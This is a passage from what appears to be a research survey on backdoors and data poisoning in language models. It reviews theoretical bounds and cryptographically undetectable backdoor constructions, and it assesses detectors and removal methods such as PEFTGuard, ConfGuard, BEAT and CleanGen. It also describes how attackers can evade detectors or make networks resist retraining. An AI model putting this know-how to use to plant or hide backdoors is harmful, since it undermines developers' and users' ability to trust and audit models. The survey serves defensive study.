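where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data and the poison rate, and this $C$ is unrelated to the penalty above. The effect rises with $\alpha$, peaks and then falls. When the training trigger is very strong, the model can recognise it with only a small weight, and that weight barely responds to the weaker trigger at test time. For small poison rates, $A$ and $C$ are both roughly proportional to $\phi$, so the height of the peak is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi}$. Even the best choice of trigger strength can't fully make up for dilution.

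The table compares what these results imply when extra clean data lowers the poison rate a hundredfold.

| Theory | Consequence of a hundredfold lower poison rate |
|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, trigger absent from clean data | The same number of poisoned examples is enough |
| Peinemann and colleagues, unused direction | One example of the same strength is enough |
| Peinemann and colleagues, ordinary direction | The guarantee needs an example about 100 times stronger |
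| Seddik and Seddik, without the squared term | The trigger must be 10 times stronger |
| Seddik and Seddik, with the squared term | The trigger must be about 3.2 times stronger |
| Flynn and colleagues | The largest possible effect is about a tenth as big |

The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only when clean data never uses the trigger's direction. This supports the idea that an attack's success depends on the poison's share of the examples containing the trigger. None of the theories predicts the thresholds that Souly and colleagues measured or explains why 250 documents worked in pretraining and 100 did not. A predictive theory would have to include the learning rate, the order of the data and the target behaviour. It would also have to explain why the agent backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested needed at least 750 examples.

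*The Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) seems to conflict with the experiments. It proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, the best possible defence for a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate at most about $N/n$ poisoned ones. For a task that takes 1,000 examples, the limit would be about 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, or 1,000 in a dataset of a million. Both could be right, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and the experiments used ordinary training. Extra clean data might protect a developer who uses a training method designed to exploit it, even though it does little in ordinary training.

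### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An attacker who controls training can do more than one who only supplies data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a few details of an application and reverse the decision.

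A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of this definition, the algorithm can only submit inputs to the model and read the outputs. In the white-box version, it also sees the model's weights.

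The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. An inspector without the key can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires the same assumption. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the checker.

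The white-box construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who can read the weights, but only in a special kind of network. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the final layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the attacker's key to an input reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

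Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because developers normally train all the layers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 construction extends white-box undetectability to some neural networks and language models. But it requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

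Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to further training. The attacker adds a layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. This is much stronger persistence than any in the experiments, but a developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would quickly notice that training had no effect.

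A defender who can recognise a triggered input when it arrives may not need to find the backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker changes a function so that its answer differs from the original on a randomly chosen trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender relearns the function from random inputs, which probably miss the altered ones, and checks whether the relearned function and the attacker's function give the same answer on the input.

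If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Their attacker, like Goldwasser and colleagues', writes the altered function directly.

### When the attacker supplies only data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't prevent a defender with many labelled examples from reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko calls this rule the verifier, $V$. It outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs.

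The result has several conditions:

- The defender has white-box access, which includes the weights and any system prompt, and knows the training procedure.
- The model is self-contained, so it doesn't ask an outside service whether an input is a trigger.
- Information about $V$ enters training only through the labels, and the training inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs.
- The defender has examples from that distribution with correct labels.

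The main lemma turns the attack into a way of learning $V$. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples and $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ the model trained on them. Let $B$ be a simple check of whether the model shows the target behaviour on an input. Together they define a new rule,

$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),x\big)$$

which predicts whether $x$ is a trigger by seeing whether the backdoor fires. Suppose it misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The rule's overall error is then

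$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

If the attack works, the attacker's procedure has learned $V$ from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples from the same distribution can run that procedure and expect similar accuracy. If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, poisoning can't install it either.

An attacker might try to get around this by making the verifier depend on a secret key. Kaneko's key-localisation proposition shows that the key must be in the input or the weights, because the model is self-contained. If the key is in the prompt or another part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it could have got there only through the labels, so the lemma applies again. The result does not cover the attacks of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker adds the signature checker directly or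 tampers with the random numbers used in training.

Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The first verifier checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The second multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after dividing by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate on the first verifier, and the defender's models were 85% to 93% accurate. On the second, both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

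Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover some attacks that have worked in experiments. It excludes the inductive backdoors that Betley and colleagues built, because the trigger never appears in the training data and the training and test inputs therefore come from different distributions. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised using knowledge of the verifier. Nobody has shown that either approach gives cryptographic protection, but Kaneko's proof doesn't rule it out.

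### From learnable to detectable

A verifier that is learnable in principle can still be hard to find in practice, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and can't get them by looking at the weights. Suppose an attacker used 250 triggered examples and the trigger appears in one of every million user prompts. A defender would have to collect about 250 million prompts to see that many, and would have to recognise the target behaviour each time. If only the attacker knows the trigger phrase, ordinary traffic may not contain it at all. A few confirmed incidents might be enough to reveal a single fixed phrase, though.

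Kaneko measured how many examples a defender needs for reconstruction when a trigger requires between one and ten strings to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attack, or the next sample size tested, roughly three times as many. Kaneko then generated likely triggers with Piccolo, an existing search method, and labelled them by checking how the backdoored model responded. Compared with having correct labels, this took no more examples for one or two strings and about three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started with the attacker's target response, which a real defender often wouldn't know.

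Reconstructing a trigger is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box construction, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, but someone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract the two and recover the key. A model trained on poisoned data, by contrast, may show statistical signs of tampering long before anyone has seen a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability for this reason. They cite methods that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal features, but they don't prove the claim.

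## Tests of detection and removal

A developer can look for signs of poisoning in the training data, the trained weights or the model's outputs. A company that fine-tunes its own model has access to all three. Someone who downloads an adapter, a small file of LoRA weights that users add to a model, rarely has the data it was trained on. A customer of an online service sees only the outputs.

A detector can miss poisoned cases or flag clean ones. Its true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of poisoned cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Papers often combine the two rates in one number, AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned case a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

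### How many alarms would be real

None of these numbers tells a developer how many alarms to believe, because that also depends on how common poisoning is. Nobody knows the real prevalence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 1,000 on a public hub contains a backdoor, and that a scanner has 95% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. The share of its alarms that are real is then

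$$\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.02\times 0.999}\approx 4.5\%$$

In 100,000 models, the scanner would flag 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 1,998 clean ones, or about 21 false alarms for each poisoned model found. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 90 poisoned models and 40 false alarms, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They might not be, since an unusual but harmless model could trigger both tests.

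The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

### Searching the training data

A poisoned dataset can pass a hash check if its publisher put the poison there, so a developer also has to examine the text. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, proposed an early test based on counting words. It assumes that the model sorts texts into known classes, such as positive and negative reviews. For each word $w$ and each possible target class $y_t$, it calculates

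$$\mathrm{LLR}(w)=\log\frac{\hat P(w\mid y=y_t)}{\hat P(w\mid y\ne y_t)}$$

where $\hat P$ is the word's share of all the words in the examples with that label. A trigger that occurs mostly in one class gets a high score, but so do ordinary words of praise. The second step therefore inserts the highest-scoring words into examples from the other class and checks whether the fine-tuned model changes its answer.

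Raghuram and colleagues tried this on FLAN-T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters, after poisoning 5% of the positive film reviews in its training set. The trigger was an ordinary adverb, and the labels were correct. The adverb scored highest of any word, at 2.71, but the next word scored nearly as high, at 2.34. The second step clearly separated the two words, because inserting the adverb made the model call 91% of the negative training reviews positive. The adverb's score was also unusually high when they poisoned only 1% or 3% of the positive reviews.

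They searched for a trigger that pointed towards the negative class and correctly found none, but one check on one dataset is too little to estimate a false positive rate. The test also needed a looser threshold for mislabelled poison and for triggers that varied among synonyms, which left more candidate words to try. Mislabelled poison is probably harder to find this way because an attack needs so few examples of it. In one of their attacks, 20 were enough for a 100% success rate.

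The method works less well when the poison is sparse and the trigger is a common word. If a word appears 500 times in each of two equally large classes and an attacker adds it to 50 more examples in one of them, its score rises only to about $\log 1.1\approx 0.1$, far too low to stand out. An invented phrase added to 50 examples would stand out because it would never occur in the other class.

Training data for a chatbot usually has no classes to compare. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters that don't need classes, a word-frequency check and a language-model judge, but each failed on at least one poisoned dataset.

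### Inspecting the weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights alone. An adapter records how fine-tuning changed the model, so a backdoor may leave a recognisable pattern in it. PEFTGuard multiplies the adapter's thin matrices together to get the full change to two weight matrices in each layer, stacks the results and passes them to a small neural network. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains about a billion numbers. The defender doesn't have to run the language model or know the trigger, but needs a collection of clean and backdoored adapters to train the classifier.

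The team built 13,300 adapters. A typical experiment used 500 of them, half backdoored, and kept 100 for testing. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, detection accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100%. The best competing method reached 88% on a sentiment task and 51% on a task with open-ended answers.

Those results come from test sets that were half poisoned, and they don't include a separate false positive rate. Even a detector that made no errors on 50 clean adapters could have a true false positive rate of almost 6%. At that rate, the example above would produce more than 60 false alarms for each correct detection.

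PEFTGuard did much worse on attacks that were missing from its training data. The team trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on the other three, which gave 12 combinations. In 11 of them, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, close to guessing. The AUROC was higher, from 66% to 99%, so the classifier often ranked the adapters fairly well but used the wrong threshold to separate them. A defender would need examples of the new attack to correct the threshold. Training on three attacks at once, with two further techniques to help the classifier generalise, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

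The classifier correctly identified every backdoored adapter trained with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, although the backdoors in those adapters worked only 11.2% of the time. It may be detecting traces of the poisoned dataset rather than a working backdoor. If so, it would help against a dataset that defenders already know, but not against a new one.

A developer also needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the weights change, which usually means for each new base model. The number of training adapters required is manageable, since the classifier reached 97% accuracy with 100 and 100% with 200.

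Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains an identical detector and adjusts the adapter's weights to fool it. In one setting, every backdoored adapter escaped detection. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 97%. The stable accuracy does not fit their conclusion that evasion significantly degrades the model's overall performance.

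### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can also search for an input that sets off the backdoor. This is harder for text than for images, where a search can change each pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that text consists of separate tokens, so methods from computer vision need adapting. A partly correct guess may also reveal very little. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, a three-word trigger worked 99.2% of the time, while one of its words alone worked 20.9% of the time. A search that adds one word at a time could easily discard a correct word.

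Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested several searches on language models and described the results in a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the defender had the weights and knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, but did not have the trigger or the training data.

The simplest search tested about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, and recorded how often each made the model answer harmful requests. The planted trigger usually scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

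Two more advanced searches used gradients to build a trigger piece by piece. Both found text that made the models comply, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A third method used curvature, which describes how the gradient changes, to measure how strongly each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusal. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the third method scanned a vocabulary while the other two had to build the trigger. The post also doesn't report how often the third method would flag a trigger in a model that has none.

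Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Every model has countless harmless behaviours that depend on a phrase, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a blind search for triggers would raise false alarms about them. This is a good argument against blind searches, but it is less convincing as a claim about all defences, because PEFTGuard can find known types of attack without any information about the attacker's aim.

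They also doubt that researchers are studying the right attacks. Most experiments install a backdoor through a short fine-tuning run that uses little compute, which can damage the model in ways that a normal audit would notice. In their own models, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of a cleanly fine-tuned model. They think a company would be unlikely to release such a model. If they are right, some detectors may be picking up damage from crude training that a more careful attacker would avoid.

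The team assumes that the defender has no access to the training data, partly because they consider it "easy" to check the data for backdoors, so an attacker would hide the evidence. This assumption is harder to accept, because a fully informed judge missed nearly all of the poison in a separate study, led by the team's mentor, Andrew Draganov.

### Watching the outputs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, try to detect a backdoor while the model is generating text. In three training passes over 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, a fixed target sentence appears 3,000 times, while each clean example appears three times. The model memorises the sentence and reproduces it with almost complete certainty, whereas in ordinary text its confidence usually drops at points where several next words are plausible.

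ConfGuard stops the output when the model gives each of ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99%. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some online services provide.

The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and five triggers: a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles. Average detection rates ranged from 94% to almost 100%. Average false positive rates ranged from 0.6% to 18.6%, depending on the model, dataset and target text. The check added 0.4% to response time and used no extra memory. CleanGen, a rival method that compares each token with a second, clean model, made responses take 2.4 times as long.

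For ordinary chat, the false positive rate was between 3.8% and 6.0%. At that rate, a service that answered a million clean requests a day would interrupt at least 38,000 of them. The tests stopped at 50 tokens, and longer answers would probably set off more false alarms because they have more chances to contain ten predictable tokens in a row. The best window length varied by dataset, from about 9 to 14 tokens.

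ConfGuard covers many triggers but only one kind of behaviour. All three targets in the tests were fixed strings, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the whole string. The method has no obvious way to catch a brand name inside a fluent answer, a negative opinion about a politician, or a harmful answer that is different each time. It might also work less well when the model sees the target fewer times during training. Some of the backdoors in earlier experiments needed only 50 poisoned examples and a single pass, which would show the model the target 50 times instead of 3,000.

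The runtime monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built for agents had a false positive rate of 1.73%, but they tested it on only one payload.

Another output test, BEAT, looks for backdoors that switch off refusals. It adds a harmful question to the user's input and measures how much the input changes the model's answers to that question. Its developers reported an average AUROC of 99.6%. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested BEAT on five smaller models with this type of backdoor and found AUROCs from 4% to 74%. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered inputs.

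This was a hard test for BEAT because three of the five models had no safety training and so no reliable refusals to measure. An AUROC of 4% means that the score separated triggered from clean inputs well but ranked them in reverse, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. The result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is more worrying. That model did have safety training, and BEAT caught only 2% of triggered inputs despite an AUROC of 74%.

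### Removing a backdoor

A developer may prefer to clean every model instead of deciding which ones to trust, and the simplest way is to train it further on clean data. Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on 181 poisoned film reviews on 20,000 clean reviews of local businesses. On three review collections that had not contained the poison, the attack's success rate fell from 73–85% to 11–13%. On the collection that had contained it, the rate fell only from 99.2% to 86.4%, and it was still 52.9% after training on 100,000 clean reviews. A developer who tested only on the new clean data would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

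PEFTGuard reports better results with "fine-mixing", which mixes the backdoored weights with the original clean ones and then trains the result on clean data. It reduced a sentiment backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, compared with 4.6% for an unattacked model, and accuracy fell by less than one point. DPO removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy from 96.9% to 64.6%.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared six defences under the same conditions in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark published at NeurIPS in 2025. They planted two kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using five trigger designs for each. The table gives the average attack success rates.

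| Defence | Set refusal message | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (deleting some weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW (training for internal consistency) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The first figure for harmful answers is probably a mistake. It and the five results it is based on are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a different backdoor, sentiment misclassification. In the paper's main results, the harmful-answer attack had a success rate of 84.2% before any defence. Compared with that rate, five of the six defences had almost no effect. CleanGen worked much better than it may seem, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without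 the trigger.

The refusal backdoor may be easier to remove because it produces one fixed message, while harmful answers vary. Harmful compliance also depends on the model's safety training, which further training can weaken. Li and colleagues suggest this is why fine-tuning did so little. Sanderson and colleagues removed similar backdoors almost entirely with preference data that favoured safe answers, so the type of clean data probably matters a great deal.

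CleanGen needs a clean model that uses the same tokens as the suspect model. Raghuram and colleagues point out that, with defences of this kind, a developer may be able to use the clean model instead. CleanGen makes more sense when the clean model is smaller or less capable than the suspect one.

The fine-tuning survey tested four other removal methods on a backdoor that switches off refusals, planted with 20 poisoned examples out of 440. Realignment trains the model on 50 refusals. Antidote prunes weights that seem to cause harmful answers, and Safe LoRA pushes the adapter's weights back towards those of a safety-trained model. BEEAR looks for changes to the model's internal features that produce harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. Each cell shows the attack's success rate before and after the defence.

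| Model | Realignment | Antidote | Safe LoRA | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | almost no change |
| Llama, 3 billion | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% | 88% → 55% |
| Llama, 3 billion, safety-trained | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% | 2% → 4% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% | 52% → 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, safety-trained | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 21% → 1% |

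No method worked on every model, and some made things worse. After Antidote, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training answered 88% of harmful requests with no trigger, up from 4%. All four methods did little or nothing for the smallest model, which already complied with most harmful requests.

The four tests are less comparable than they appear in the survey. The same attack on the safety-trained Qwen model had a success rate of 56% before one defence and 4% before another, so the tests evidently didn't start from equally strong backdoors. Where the starting rate was only 2% or 4%, the defence had little to remove. Realignment's drop from 56% to 6% is therefore much stronger evidence that a defence works than Safe LoRA's drop from 8% to 0%.

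Removal can also fail because it changes the wrong part of the model. The survey tested a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Safe LoRA, which doesn't change that layer, eliminated the backdoor in only one of six cases. The attacker must control the weights, so this attack matters more to people who download models than to those who train on outside data.

### Why tests can flatter a defence

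In most of these tests, the defence's developers chose the attacks, often the same ones they had used to design the defence. PEFTGuard's fall from nearly 100% to about 50% shows how much this choice can affect the results. Raghuram and colleagues similarly object that participants in detection competitions, including one run by the TrojAI programme, could tune their methods on models already labelled clean or poisoned, whereas a real defender has no such labels for the next attack.

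Drawing the poisoned examples at random can also make removal look easier than it is. Muhamed and colleagues found that most random sets produce weak backdoors and a few produce strong ones, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survive clean training better. A defence that removes a typical backdoor from a random set may therefore fail to remove one from a set that an attacker picked after hundreds of trial runs. The effect on detection is harder to predict, because strong poison might leave clearer traces but an attacker could also search for sets that look ordinary. None of the tests above included such a search.

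The tests also used high poisoning rates. PEFTGuard's adapters were trained on datasets that were 5% poisoned and ConfGuard's models on datasets that were 10% poisoned, while Souly and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with less than 0.1%. Detection methods based on word counts and token confidence depend on repetition, so they are likely to be less sensitive at the low rates where attacks are most efficient.

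A weak attack can make a model look safe. The survey repeated Xuanli He and colleagues' cross-lingual attack on three models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters and found no transfer to other languages in 24 tests. The survey attributes this to the models' limited multilingual ability. But in one of the models, the attack succeeded no more than 1% of the time even in English, the language of the poisoned examples, so there was almost nothing to transfer. In the survey's version of the topic attack by Yan and colleagues, the poison made answers about Joe Biden more positive instead of more negative. Before crediting a model or a defence with resisting an attack, a tester has to show that the attack works without the defence.
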